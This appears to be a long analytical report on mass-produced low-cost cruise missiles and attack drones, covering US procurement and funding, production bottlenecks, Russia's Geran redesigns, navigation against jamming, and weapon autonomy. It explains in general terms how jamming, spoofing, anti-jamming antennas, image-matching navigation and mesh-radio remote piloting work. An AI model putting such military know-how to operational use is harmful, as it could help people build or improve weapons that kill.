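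These contracts depend on successful tests, a competition and money from Congress, which had so far authorised only five-year deals. Quwa's *Pentagon Signs Multiyear FAMM Framework Deals with Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5* (2026) reports a planned rise from about 1,000 missiles a year to nearly 8,000 by 2031. The widely repeated figure of "up to 8,000 a year", which Scanlon attributes to Anduril, covers all the companies and both versions, and applies only to the plan's final year. Since the five-year total is nearly 28,000, about 19,000 of the missiles would have to come in 2028, 2029 and 2030.

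Some money for FAMM already exists. Congress included "significant sums" for low-cost weapons in a 2025 budget act, according to *Chairman Wicker Praises Agreements to Rapidly Expand Affordable, Mass-Produced Strike Weapons*, from Senator Wicker's office. The Pentagon's budget lists 1,000 FAMM missiles for 2026. But the July frameworks did not spend that money. They still require contracts, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril, CoAspire, Zone 5 Ink Multiyear Frameworks For Low-Cost Cruise Missile Production*.

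Funding for 2027 is less secure. The $300 million for that year's missiles is in a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. If Congress does not pass it, the only money left is the $55 million in the ordinary budget for the longer-range version.

Larger attack drones have the same problem on a greater scale. *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that received $225.9 million the year before. Only $1 billion of the request is in the base budget. In mid-October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still asking for $50 billion in reconciliation money (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026).

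One-way attack drones have progressed furthest. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce LUCAS, when its stock was "in the dozens" (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War*, 2026). The first production contract, worth $30 million, would buy about 750 to 860 drones at the reported price. In August AEVEX, another American manufacturer, won a $41 million contract for one-way attack drones (Singsit, *AEVEX wins $41m contract for one-way attack drones*, 2026).

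The Pentagon delivered over 1,300 one-way attack drones to CENTCOM in 2026 by 4 November, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), which carries the official statement. The statement does not specify how many were LUCAS. In May, Missile Matters had predicted that LUCAS production would soon reach hundreds a year, with thousands possible if funding came through. The deliveries averaged about four a day over ten months, while Russia launched about 1,300 strike drones in 13 days of December 2025.

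In July and August the Navy also awarded CoAspire $70 million and Zone 5 $65 million for small cruise missiles under a programme called CHAOS, which is to supply allies as well as American forces. It bought 50 early Blackbeards, a hypersonic missile from the start-up Castelion, for $90 million. Quwa's *US Affordable Strike Programs Moved From Slideware to Contracts in August* (2026) lists all three awards. The Blackbeard contract comes to $1.8 million per missile, against a stated target of under $500,000. The sum includes design work for export, and early missiles cost more, but Castelion has yet to show it can reach the lower price. The Pentagon hopes to buy over 12,000 Blackbeards.

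| Programme | Planned purchases | Funded | Tested | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCCM | Over 10,000 in 2027–2029 | Test missiles | Live ground launch in August 2026 | Due from 2027 |
| FAMM | Nearly 28,000 in five years | Budget lists 1,000 for 2026 | Dozens of Barracuda-500 flights; Rusty Dagger flown from an F-16 | Anduril's due from 2027 |
| One-way attack drones, including LUCAS | Mass production, no published total | $30 million for LUCAS, $41 million for AEVEX | Used in combat | Over 1,300 to CENTCOM in 2026 |
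| Rusty Dagger for Ukraine | Part of an $825 million sale | In production | Used in combat | Small batches |

The last row is the best evidence that an American company can make a low-cost cruise missile that works in war. Naval News' unnamed sources say that Rusty Dagger has hit targets precisely and survived well against Russian air defences, but the article describes the batches as relatively small. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years*, confirmed in July that deliveries had begun but said it was unclear whether Ukraine was using the missile.

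### Why a simpler weapon is quicker to build

A high-end missile takes months or years to produce, mostly because of its parts. Many have only one supplier, which makes them for no other customer, and the missile can't be finished until the last part arrives. A stealthy airframe also needs tight tolerances and special coatings, which take time to apply and inspect. Leaving out the single-supplier parts and the stealthy airframe shortens both the wait for the slowest part and the work in the factory.

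About three years ago, CoAspire decided to build a cruise missile shaped like a standard 500-pound bomb, according to Trimble's *Fresh Approach Ushers In New Era For Mass-Produced Cruise Missiles*. A plain cylinder is easier to make than a faceted stealthy body, and ground crews already know how to handle that shape. Anduril says that versions of the Barracuda-500 share 90% of their parts, so the same workers can build them on the same line.

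A simple design is also easier to transfer to another factory. The US government owns the LUCAS design, as Stone and colleagues report, so it could hire several manufacturers to build the drone at once. The government has already awarded the robotics company Machina $9 million to prove that it can make LUCAS at remote sites (Altman 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*).

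Anduril says it can assemble a Barracuda-500 in about 30 hours with common hand tools. Forecast International's *Barracuda-500M Affordable Cruise Missiles at Scale* (2026) repeats the figure and adds that about 70% of the components are commercially available. It is unclear whether the 30 hours measure labour or the time from start to finish. They appear to cover only final assembly, after other companies have made the engine and the electronics.

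If the claim means 30 hours of labour per missile, building 5,000 missiles a year would take 150,000 hours, or about 80 full-time employees. At $100 an hour, including overheads, assembly would cost $3,000 per missile, or 1.5% of the roughly $200,000 price given by Forecast International. Assembly labour would then have little effect on either output or cost. If Anduril still fails to build thousands a year, the cause will most likely be testing or the supply of parts.

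A company can also meet such an assembly time on a good day, with experienced workers and every part to hand. In volume production, some parts arrive late or faulty, and inspectors send some missiles back. The number of missiles the Army accepts each month and the share that work when fired would be better evidence than the assembly time, but neither can be measured until deliveries begin.

### Engines and rocket motors

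The supply of small jet engines is probably the tightest limit on cruise missile production. The engines have to be light and cheap, yet their parts spin very fast at high temperatures, and few companies make them in quantity. Missile Matters names the supply of turbofans, an efficient type of jet engine, as a main constraint on JASSM-ER production. Williams International, an American company, supplies the engines for both JASSM-ER and Tomahawk, so the plans to expand production of the two missiles compete for its capacity.

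Low-cost missiles generally use simpler jet engines, but building them in the planned numbers requires many more engines. If the LCCM and FAMM plans both hold, American factories will need close to 10,000 small engines a year by 2029. The planned rates for JASSM-ER and Tomahawk together require about 2,100. Some of the low-cost engines will come from companies that do not supply the high-end missiles, which helps, but those companies also have to grow.

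Propeller drones largely avoid this problem because many factories can make their small piston engines, which resemble those in light aircraft and motorcycles. This is a large part of why Russia can build thousands of Shaheds a month while the United States builds hundreds of jet-powered missiles a year.

A missile launched from the ground needs a solid rocket motor to get it into the air, because it lacks the speed and height of one dropped from an aircraft. Forecast International calls these motors one of the most persistent bottlenecks in American missile production. Anduril has become the country's third supplier, with a plant in Mississippi funded by $75 million of its own private money and $58 million from the government. Making its own motors protects Anduril from this shortage, but the other LCCM companies still have to obtain motors from suppliers. *Leidos prepares US supply chain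 for cruise missile production* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Leidos was still organising its suppliers in November 2026.

### Explosives

Explosives are a relatively weak constraint on production. If each of the 38,000 planned LCCM and FAMM missiles carried a 45 kg warhead, they would need less than 1,700 tonnes of explosive over five years, because part of a warhead's weight is casing. An American 155 mm artillery shell holds about 11 kg of explosive, and the US Army's goal is to produce 100,000 shells a month. The missiles would therefore use no more explosive than about seven weeks of shell production at that rate.

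Missile production is limited by how few plants make military explosives. The United States stopped producing TNT in 1986 and does not expect its new plant in Kentucky to be ready until 2028. One factory in Tennessee makes nearly all US RDX and HMX, which are more powerful than TNT and used in many missile warheads. An accident there would delay both cheap and expensive missiles. New missile companies also have to compete with the shell programme for space at the plants that fill warheads.

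### Electronics and Chinese parts

Commercial electronics are cheap because factories make them by the million for other products, but they are also hard to keep from an enemy. CNN reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian investigators had taken apart a captured Iranian-made Shahed and traced 40 of the 52 components they examined to American companies. Most were ordinary parts that anyone could buy through a distributor.

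Russia depends more on China, and not only for the cheap Shahed components that CSIS noted. In July 2025 Reuters reported on the Garpiya, a Russian drone similar to the Shahed that depends on an imported Chinese engine. Documents Reuters had seen showed a contract for more than 6,000 in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, and more than 1,500 deliveries by April. These figures are better evidence than most on Russian output because they record funded orders and deliveries.

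Faster weapons may increase this dependence. Ukraine's military intelligence service says that the jet engine in the Geran-5 is also Chinese. Russia could replace imported piston engines with its own more easily than it could replace small jet engines, for the same reasons that jet engines limit production in America.

American companies have a milder version of this supply problem. Forecast International warns that globally sourced commercial components could leave the Barracuda-500 vulnerable as production grows. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in the small electric motors that move control surfaces. Manufacturers can build a few hundred missiles from stockpiled parts, but they need a steady supply to build ten thousand a year.

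The Pentagon has begun to fund alternatives. In August 2026 it committed to lend $820 million to Performance Drone Works, an American company, for a large new source of drone components, according to Law360's *DOD Pledges $820M Loan For Drone Parts Manufacturing*. TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts* connects the loan to a wider effort to remove foreign parts from American drones. The loan should help with the supply of electronics and electric motors, but it covers drone parts in general and is unlikely to produce many jet engines for cruise missiles. Domestic parts will probably also cost more at first, which would weaken the case for a weapon justified by its low unit cost.

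### Testing

According to Flores (2026), in *Distinguished Visitors Witness Live J-REX Missile Launch and Tech Showcase*, the LCCM missiles have to work against targets on land and at sea, survive air defences and be practical for soldiers to use. The live launch at White Sands in New Mexico on 19 August 2026 was a step towards this. The official account does not name the missile or its manufacturer, though Quwa cites a report that it was Anduril's. A demonstration for invited guests shows that a missile can fly, but not how often it fails.

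It takes many test flights to show that a missile is reliable. To be 95% confident that it works at least nine times in ten, testers need 29 successes in a row, or more flights if any fail. Cheap missiles make this easier to afford. At $300,000 each, 29 missiles cost $8.7 million, whereas 29 JASSMs at the usual price cost almost $38 million. But every company needs, at the same time, test ranges and engineers to study the results, and cheaper missiles don't increase the supply of either.

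The schedule leaves little room for failures. In July 2026 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, said the first FAMM missiles were on track to begin production that autumn, according to Quwa. The same month Anduril said it would carry out the first ground and flight tests of its wing-launched version "in the next several months". If such tests reveal a fault after production has started, the company has to repair finished missiles as well as change the design. Commercial parts also complicate production because their makers often discontinue or alter them, and each substitute may need its own tests.

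### Ukraine's Flamingo

The FP-5 Flamingo is a hard case for judging production because its use in combat is confirmed, but its promised output is much larger than that use demonstrates. The Ukrainian company Fire Point revealed the missile in August 2025. It weighs about six tonnes, far more than a Barracuda-500, and has a claimed range of 3,000 km and a warhead of over a tonne. *Ukraine's cheap Flamingo missile is already pushing the US* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it costs about half as much as a Tomahawk and flies twice as far. That puts it near the boundary between low-cost and high-end missiles, depending on which Tomahawk price is used.

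Fire Point told the Associated Press in August 2025 that it was building about one Flamingo a day and hoped to reach seven a day by October. It would have built about 1,000 by late February 2026 at seven a day from the start of October, or about 180 at one a day from late August.

Confirmed use in those months was much smaller. A video of the first known strike, on a Russian security-service post in Crimea at the end of August 2025, showed three missiles taking off. Ukraine's General Staff confirmed further use in November. In February 2026 Ukraine said that Flamingos had hit a ballistic-missile factory in Votkinsk, deep inside Russia. These strikes show that the missile can fly a very long way and hit an important target, but they do not suggest an arsenal of a thousand.

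Ukraine does not publish its missile deliveries, and it may have held some missiles back for larger attacks or launched others without announcing them. But it was under constant bombardment and had strong reasons to use every long-range missile it could get. An output of one missile a day or less therefore fits the record up to early 2026 much better than seven a day.

Engine supply and Russian strikes have probably limited production of Fire Point's Flamingo missile. The Flamingo uses an engine designed for a Soviet-era training jet. Existing engines let Fire Point start production quickly, but output could not grow for long without a new source. The company's factories are also within range of Russian weapons. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in February 2026 that a Russian strike had destroyed one of the missile's production lines.

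## How the weapons navigate, and how jamming drives redesign

Before launching a one-way attack drone or a low-cost cruise missile, the crew loads a route made up of coordinates, which usually bends around known air defences and ends at the target. In flight, the autopilot repeatedly estimates the weapon's position, compares it with the route and steers to correct any difference. Estimating the position is harder than steering, and a defender can interfere with it without shooting at the weapon.

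Satellite navigation gives the best estimate of position when it works. A receiver times the signals from at least four satellites and calculates the one position that fits all the delays. This position is usually accurate to within a few metres, and the error does not grow during the flight. But the satellites are about 20,000 km away, and their signals are so faint at ground level that even a modest transmitter can jam them. A defender can also spoof the receiver by broadcasting imitation signals that make it calculate a false position.

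Inertial navigation needs no outside signals, so nobody can jam it. Sensors measure how the weapon accelerates and turns, and a computer adds up these movements to estimate how far and in which direction the weapon has travelled. Small measurement errors also add up, so the estimate gets steadily worse.

If a weapon's position estimate drifted by 1 km per hour of flight, an illustrative rate that cheap sensors often exceed, a Shahed-136 on a 900 km flight would fly for almost five hours and miss by about 5 km. A Barracuda-500 would take about an hour and miss by about 1 km. Both warheads are too small to damage the target from those distances.

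But jammers rarely cover a whole route. If they cover only the last 50 km, the Shahed flies without satellite signals for 16 minutes and misses by about 270 metres, while the Barracuda flies without them for three minutes and misses by about 54 metres. Speed therefore partly protects a weapon against jamming. The type of target also matters, because a weapon that lands 270 metres off will usually miss a particular transformer but may still hit an apartment block.

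### Matching pictures to maps

A camera can correct the drift. The crew stores reference pictures of places along the route, and the camera photographs the ground during the flight. Software matches the photograph to a stored picture to find the weapon's position, and the computer resets its inertial estimate. With the same illustrative drift, a drone that found a match every half hour would stray no more than about 500 metres, and a match just before the target could reduce the error to a few metres. Long gaps between matches make the next one harder, because the software has to search a larger area.

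American Tomahawks have used this method since the 1980s. *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) describes a simplified Russian equivalent, Susanin, which appeared on Gerans in 2026. Jamming cannot affect the matching itself, but fog, heavy rain and darkness can. New buildings, floods or felled forests make the stored pictures outdated. Water, snowfields and desert have almost nothing to match, so the drone depends on its other navigation systems there. An older method, which compares the height of the terrain with a stored map, works better in darkness and bad weather but worse over flat ground.

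All four missiles in the American LCCM programme rely mainly on satellite and inertial navigation, according to Missile Matters. It lists image-based navigation as confirmed for two of them, Zone 5's Rusty Dagger and the ground-launched version of Anduril's Barracuda-500, and as plausible for the CoAspire and Leidos missiles. Image-based navigation would be of little help on a long flight over the sea. At the illustrative drift rate, a missile crossing 500 km of water at 930 km/h, with its satellite signals jammed throughout, would be more than 500 metres off course by the time it reached the coast and could use landmarks to correct its course.

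### The contest over satellite signals

CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a 2026 study by Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera, follows Russia's changes to the Geran over four years of war. Much of the evidence comes from drones that Ukrainians recovered. A wreck shows only the latest date a change could have been made, so the intervals between changes are approximate.

Russia's main answer to jamming has been an antenna that suppresses signals from the directions where it detects interference. Each design can reject only a limited number of jammers at once, so Ukraine adds jammers and Russia fits a larger antenna. Russia replaced the original Iranian receiver in mid-2023. A stronger design was in use by January 2025, and others followed in March, June and at the end of that year. Ukrinform's *Росіяни на антенах «Шахедів» вдвічі збільшили кількість елементів* (2026) reported in October that Russia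 had doubled the number of antenna elements again. *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) cites intelligence officials and experts who say Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone.

A flawed antenna may explain why Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May. A Ukrainian analyst later shared what appears to be a Russian technical report attributing the increase to a design flaw in a new antenna. The explanation is uncertain because CSIS could not establish that Gerans carried that antenna. It would also make most sense if the interception rate counted jammed drones as intercepted.

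A Ukrainian air force official said in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. "Neutralise" covers several outcomes. For *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interviewed an officer whose unit found that some drones turn back when they lose their signal. By switching a jammer on and off, the unit could keep such a drone circling until it ran out of fuel. Other drones keep flying. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's president, says that electronic warfare can neither bring down a Shahed nor steer it to a chosen area. Both accounts can be true if drones vary in how they react to jamming. A jammed drone still carries its warhead and may hit someone when it comes down.

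24 Канал's *Россия модернизирует "Шахеды" и ракеты для обхода РЭБ* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Russia had also upgraded the Shaheds' inertial navigation, the other half of their guidance system. Better satellite receivers seem to have made Russia's guided bombs significantly more accurate that year despite Ukrainian jamming, according to researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026).

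Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* argues that Ukrainian jamming "worked too well" because it forced Russian developers to innovate. Jamming probably did force them to innovate, but if Ukraine had not jammed satellite signals, the cheapest Gerans would have hit their targets for years. Ukraine also builds its own jammers but has to import its most effective anti-aircraft missiles, so even temporarily successful jamming saves missiles that it cannot easily replace.

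### From a taped-on modem to a remote pilot

The first Gerans could not send anything back to Russia. In November 2023 Ukrainians found one with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem was reporting the drone's position over Ukraine's phone network. Russian planners could infer air defences where the reports stopped and send later drones around them. Some months later, another Geran also carried a camera.

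By early 2025 the modem was standard equipment on two series of Gerans, and by June almost all Gerans had one. It was taped to the outside until late in the year, when it moved inside the body. Russia also tried a Starlink satellite terminal, which turned up on a Geran in September 2024. CSIS counts this as an idea that Russia dropped, but *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026) lists Starlink-linked Shaheds among the jam-resistant versions, so Russia may have returned to it.

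In the summer of 2025 Russia began fitting its drones with mesh radios, which relay signals from drone to drone deep into Ukraine and reroute them if a drone is lost. This works only with enough drones in the air, and by early 2026 every series of Geran had joined the network. Some drones flew in circles just to relay signals. If a drone carried a camera, an operator in Russia could watch live video, look for a target and steer the drone into it. Hvylya also describes Russia trying to turn its long-range drones into something like first-person-view weapons, first over mobile networks and then over mesh radio.

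Russia mostly responded to heavy jamming by adding remote operators rather than making its drones more autonomous, even though onboard software needs no radio link. Operators were probably cheaper and more reliable. They can recognise a vehicle that has moved, or see that an earlier drone has already destroyed the target, without anyone having to train software for the task. The cameras and radios were already on sale, many of them from Chinese firms.

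Remote control is vulnerable because it depends on a communications link, which Ukraine attacked. Safronov (2026) reports in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* that, according to Beskrestnov, Ukraine installed jammers at hundreds of sites across Kyiv in a few weeks. Beskrestnov said this forced Russia to pause, upgrade its drones and look for alternatives.

On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs in daytime. They killed nine people, injured 47 and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. According to Beskrestnov in NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), one set of jammers had blocked satellite navigation and another had blocked remote control, so the drones fell back on their own guidance and struck more or less at random.

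Beskrestnov has a stake in the jamming system's reputation, and he drew his conclusion from the pattern of hits. But Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, also reports that the drones used autonomous guidance, which Russia began developing in 2023. She cites analysts who suspect that the recent daytime raids are meant to train and calibrate it. Russia may thus have preferred a human operator only while the radio link worked. When a defence cuts that link, the attacker has a strong reason to let software choose the target.

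### Jet engines and new airframes

Until 2026, Russia made all these changes to what was essentially the original Iranian airframe. That kept production running but limited the drone's speed. Iran's jet-powered Shahed-238 appeared in Ukraine in January 2024, and about a year later Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was setting up its own production line. Reed dates the resulting Geran-3's operational use to late 2025. Its airframe was too weak for the stresses of jet-powered flight.

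Russia then designed two new airframes, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, and introduced both in 2026. By August, Ukrainian intelligence was reporting that Russia had stopped making the Geran-3. According to *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026), the Geran-4 flies fast and high enough to evade many of Ukraine's cheap interceptors.

Image matching came next. The first report of a Geran-5 with this ability came on 27 September 2026, about eight months after Ukraine first described the drone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Reportedly Starts Using New Geran-5 Drone With Cruise Missile-Style Navigation*. Ukrainian military intelligence published details on 5 October and said upgraded Geran-4s had it too. Russia had already tried similar technology on smaller drones, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026).

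| Change to the Geran | First known use | Later stage | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger anti-jamming antenna | January 2025 | New versions in March, June and late 2025, and in October 2026 | Two to ten months between versions |
| Mobile-network modem | November 2023 | On almost all Gerans by June 2025 | 19 months |
| Jet engine | January 2024 (Iranian-built) | Russian version in operation in late 2025 | Nearly two years |
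| Mesh radio | Summer 2025 | On every series by early 2026 | Roughly half a year |

### Does speed matter more than initial quality?

CSIS concludes from this history that in a long war, each side finds answers to the other's weapons, so even an excellent weapon soon loses its advantage. Lasting advantage therefore depends more on being able to keep changing a weapon than on starting with the best one. Bondar and Errera argue that Russia has this ability because battlefield results go straight to two factories with competing designs, and that the United States is not organised to match it.

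They say the Russian redesign cycle takes weeks, but their own dates do not support this. Their best example is a Geran that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025, whose satellite receiver had been installed on 8 October. This shows that a finished drone can reach the battlefield within a week, but not that engineers can design, test and mass-produce a change that quickly. Most of the intervals in the table are several months or longer, and Reed likewise expects new variants "on a months-long cadence". That is still fast compared with the American project that led to the Barracuda-500, which began in 2024 and from which Anduril expects to start deliveries to the Air Force in 2027.

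The premise that advantages fade is better supported. "Any advantage you get is temporary," Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk. The succession of antennas fits this well.

Image matching fits the pattern of jamming driving redesign less well, because jammers still cannot defeat it even though Tomahawks have had it for about forty years. Russia spent more than three years improving the Geran's resistance to jamming before fitting it with image matching, which avoids the problem. A better weapon at the start would have made several of those redesigns less urgent, but it would have cost more in 2022.

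Ukraine may still find low-cost ways to counter the cameras. A presidential adviser has warned that mass night attacks might force Ukraine to turn off the lights on roads and highways (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*). Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field.

The initial quality of the airframe also mattered. Russia could add radios and antennas to the Iranian design for years, but it could not make it withstand jet speeds. CSIS notes that Russia cut drone output while it converted production lines to the new models, so redesign can mean fewer drones get built.

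Despite four years of redesign, the share of Russia's drones that got through fell from about 10% in 2022–2024 to between 4% and 7% in major strikes in mid-2026, with decoys included and jammed drones counted as stopped.

An unchanged Geran would almost certainly have done worse, and the 97% interception rate of May 2024 roughly indicates how much worse. But Ukraine was changing its defences at least as fast as Russia was changing the drone, and it built the jamming system over Kyiv in weeks. When both sides adapt quickly, redesign keeps a weapon useful but doesn't necessarily put either side ahead. Russia hit more targets over this period mainly because it launched far more drones.

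The value of fast redesign also depends on how long the war lasts. Russia's shortest interval between antenna designs was about two months. In a six-week war, both sides would fight largely with the hardware they started with, although they might still update software. Initial quality and stockpile size would matter most. The CSIS argument is persuasive for a war of attrition like the one in Ukraine, but weak for a short campaign.

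### What American rules prevent, and what they protect

CSIS identifies three obstacles to redesigning weapons as quickly in the United States. Weapons programmes usually depend on a single main contractor, whereas Russia has two factories building rival versions of the same drone. Qualification standards treat commercial parts as a risk to be managed. Changing a weapon already in service requires a formal engineering proposal. CSIS grants that most of these rules exist "for defensible reasons" but does not explain them.

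Safety is the clearest reason to track changes to a missile's parts closely. A Geran crew launches the drone from the ground and handles it little after that. An American missile may hang under a manned aircraft or spend months in a ship's magazine. In 1967 a rocket fired accidentally on the deck of the carrier USS Forrestal started a fire that killed 134 sailors. A replacement battery or igniter that seems harmless on a workbench can be dangerous on an aircraft or ship, so engineers need to know exactly which version of every part is on board.

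Storage is another reason. The Geran that fell on 15 October 2025 had to work for a week, but the United States is buying missiles to keep in containers for years, and a commercial part that works well today may not last that long. Some restrictions on parts also guard against an enemy cutting off the supply or tampering with the parts. In 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon from buying drones with certain Chinese components, such as cameras and radios, the same kinds of parts that Russia used to modify the Geran quickly.

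Testing protects reliability, but repeating it after every change uses up weapons. Showing 90% reliability takes 29 flights, so testing each of the five antenna versions that Russia introduced from January 2025 would take 145 weapons. That many low-cost cruise missiles would cost $43.5 million at $300,000 each, while LUCAS drones would cost about $5 million at $35,000 each. LUCAS, a propeller drone launched from the ground, also puts no pilot at risk, so the case for looser rules is much stronger for it than for a missile carried under the wing of an F-16.

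The point about single contractors is already somewhat out of date, because several companies are competing in both the LCCM and FAMM programmes. But they are building different missiles, so an improvement by one does not automatically reach the others. LUCAS is closer to the Russian arrangement because the government owns its design.

Peacetime rules also don't always hold in wartime. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force developed a new bomb for deep bunkers, the GBU-28, in about a month and dropped two before the fighting ended. Making a handful of bombs in an emergency is much easier than changing a production line, but the example suggests that the rules slow American engineers less than the lack of an enemy to learn from does. Russia launches thousands of drones a month against real defences, and no American test range can offer anything similar. Among the American low-cost cruise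 missiles, Rusty Dagger has the best chance of getting such experience, because Ukraine has reportedly been firing it at Russian targets.

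## How much of the attack is autonomous

When Ukrainian jammers blocked satellite navigation and remote control over Kyiv on 2 December 2026, Russia's jet-powered drones flew on under their own guidance. The V-1 also flew without anyone steering it in 1944, so this alone is weak evidence of how autonomous the drones were.

An attack involves several tasks, and software can take over each separately. The weapon has to fly a route. Near the end of the flight, it may have to recognise a chosen target in a camera or radar picture. If nobody has chosen a particular target, it has to select one from whatever it finds. Weapons that attack together may coordinate their routes, timing or targets. At some point, a person or a machine has to decide to strike.

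In the table, "fielded" means armed forces use the function, "demonstrated" means a test has shown it, and "advertised" means only the maker's description supports it.

| Function | Basic Shahed-136 | LUCAS | Barracuda-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a route | Fielded | Fielded | Demonstrated |
| Recognising a chosen target | Absent | Advertised, with planned software | Depends on the buyer's sensor; no published results |
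| Selecting among targets | Absent | Unclear from the advertising | No published results |
| Coordinating with other weapons | Absent | Advertised, with planned software | Advertised |
| Deciding to strike | A person, before launch | A person, before launch or by satellite link | A person, before launch |

Sandboxx News' *America's LUCAS kamikaze drones will get a lot scarier* reports that LUCAS crews have so far used the drone much as Iran and Russia use theirs, by entering the target's coordinates and having the drone fly there. Anduril markets the Barracuda-500 as an autonomous vehicle that can work in groups, but its publicly described tests have mostly covered launch and flight.

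Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, a forerunner of the Harop, circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signals match a stored list. Radars are easy to recognise because they broadcast. Choosing among silent objects by camera is harder, but some smaller drones now do it. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that a Russian one-way drone called the V2U could search for and select targets itself. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that did the same using a map drawn by a person. The person presumably set the limits of the search, and the software chose a target within them.

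### What Hivemind would add to LUCAS

In May 2026 the Pentagon's research and engineering office chose Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI, to fly LUCAS drones in groups. Newdick (2026) reports in *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* that the drones would reroute around air defences, divide tasks among themselves and continue their mission under jamming. One operator would direct the group and could override it or change its objectives. Only a few drones would need satellite terminals, because those could relay commands to the others.

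Shield AI has been inconsistent about who would decide to strike. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026) quotes the company's promise that LUCAS would "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention". But Newdick writes that human operators keep authority over strikes, and Brandon Tseng, the company's president, told him that a human always makes the moral decision to use lethal force. The company's promise and Tseng's statement can both be true if the software decides only on routes and manoeuvres.

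Tseng compared the arrangement to a cruise missile, where a person decides to launch and the software carries out that decision. The comparison works if the person chose the target before launch. If a group of drones finds a new target four hours into its flight, the launch decision did not cover that target, and someone still has to decide whether to hit it.

According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program*, the Pentagon planned to demonstrate ten or more LUCAS drones under a single operator in autumn 2026, but the contract does not guarantee adoption. No report of the demonstration seems to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon office did not respond when Breaking Defense asked about the timetable and whether other companies were taking part.

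Hivemind has coordinated other aircraft. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a test in which it flew a V-BAT reconnaissance drone in formation with several Hornet drones and adjusted to new instructions in the air. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, November 2026) reports that it also flew a group of the Air Force's new reusable uncrewed combat aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *T-REX Demo*, which is more directly relevant to jamming, describes a group of defensive drones that held its formation after two of them temporarily lost their links. All three accounts rest on the companies' own descriptions, and none of the tests involved a defended target.

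In Shield AI's boldest claim, Tseng told Newdick that one in ten one-way attack drones used to hit its target in Ukraine, and that with the company's software "now they're 10 out of 10". *LUCAS drones* (Annati, 2026) repeats this as "nearly 10 out of 10". Neither account gives the number of flights, the kind of target or the strength of the defences. If the claim rests on only ten flights, the evidence is weak, because a drone with a true hit rate of 74% would hit all ten targets about one time in twenty.

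Better software also doesn't help a drone that a gun crew has already shot down, so a hit rate near 100% is plausible only against weakly defended targets or if the count excludes drones lost on the way.

The software could still be good value. Tseng said that the cheapest Ukrainian drones using it have a range of about 62 miles (100 km) and cost $8,000, including about $1,000 for the software and its hardware. If a $7,000 drone without them hits 10% of the time, each target struck costs $70,000. The $8,000 version matches that cost if it hits 11.4% of the time.

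CENTCOM released no hit rates for LUCAS during the Iran war and does not appear to have released any since. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the drones "indispensable", but without a count of launches and hits there is no baseline for judging a version with Hivemind.

### How well software recognises targets

Developers train target-recognition software on large numbers of labelled images. In flight, the software marks objects in the sensor picture and scores how closely each resembles the target. The weapon then steers towards an object whose score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces attacks on the wrong objects but makes the weapon miss more real targets.

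The best-known combat figures are for first-person-view drones. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study of AI in Ukraine's armed forces reported that automated guidance in the last part of the flight raised their success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A pilot picks the target on live video and the software then follows it, so the drone can still hit if jamming cuts the link near the ground. A long-range missile has a harder task because it must find its target without help after a flight of an hour or more.

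Recognition without that help has been less reliable. In December 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force program that looked for missiles in images. Developers had trained it on pictures from one angle. When the Air Force tested it on pictures from another angle, it was right about 25% of the time, but its estimate of its own accuracy was 90%. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition system. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

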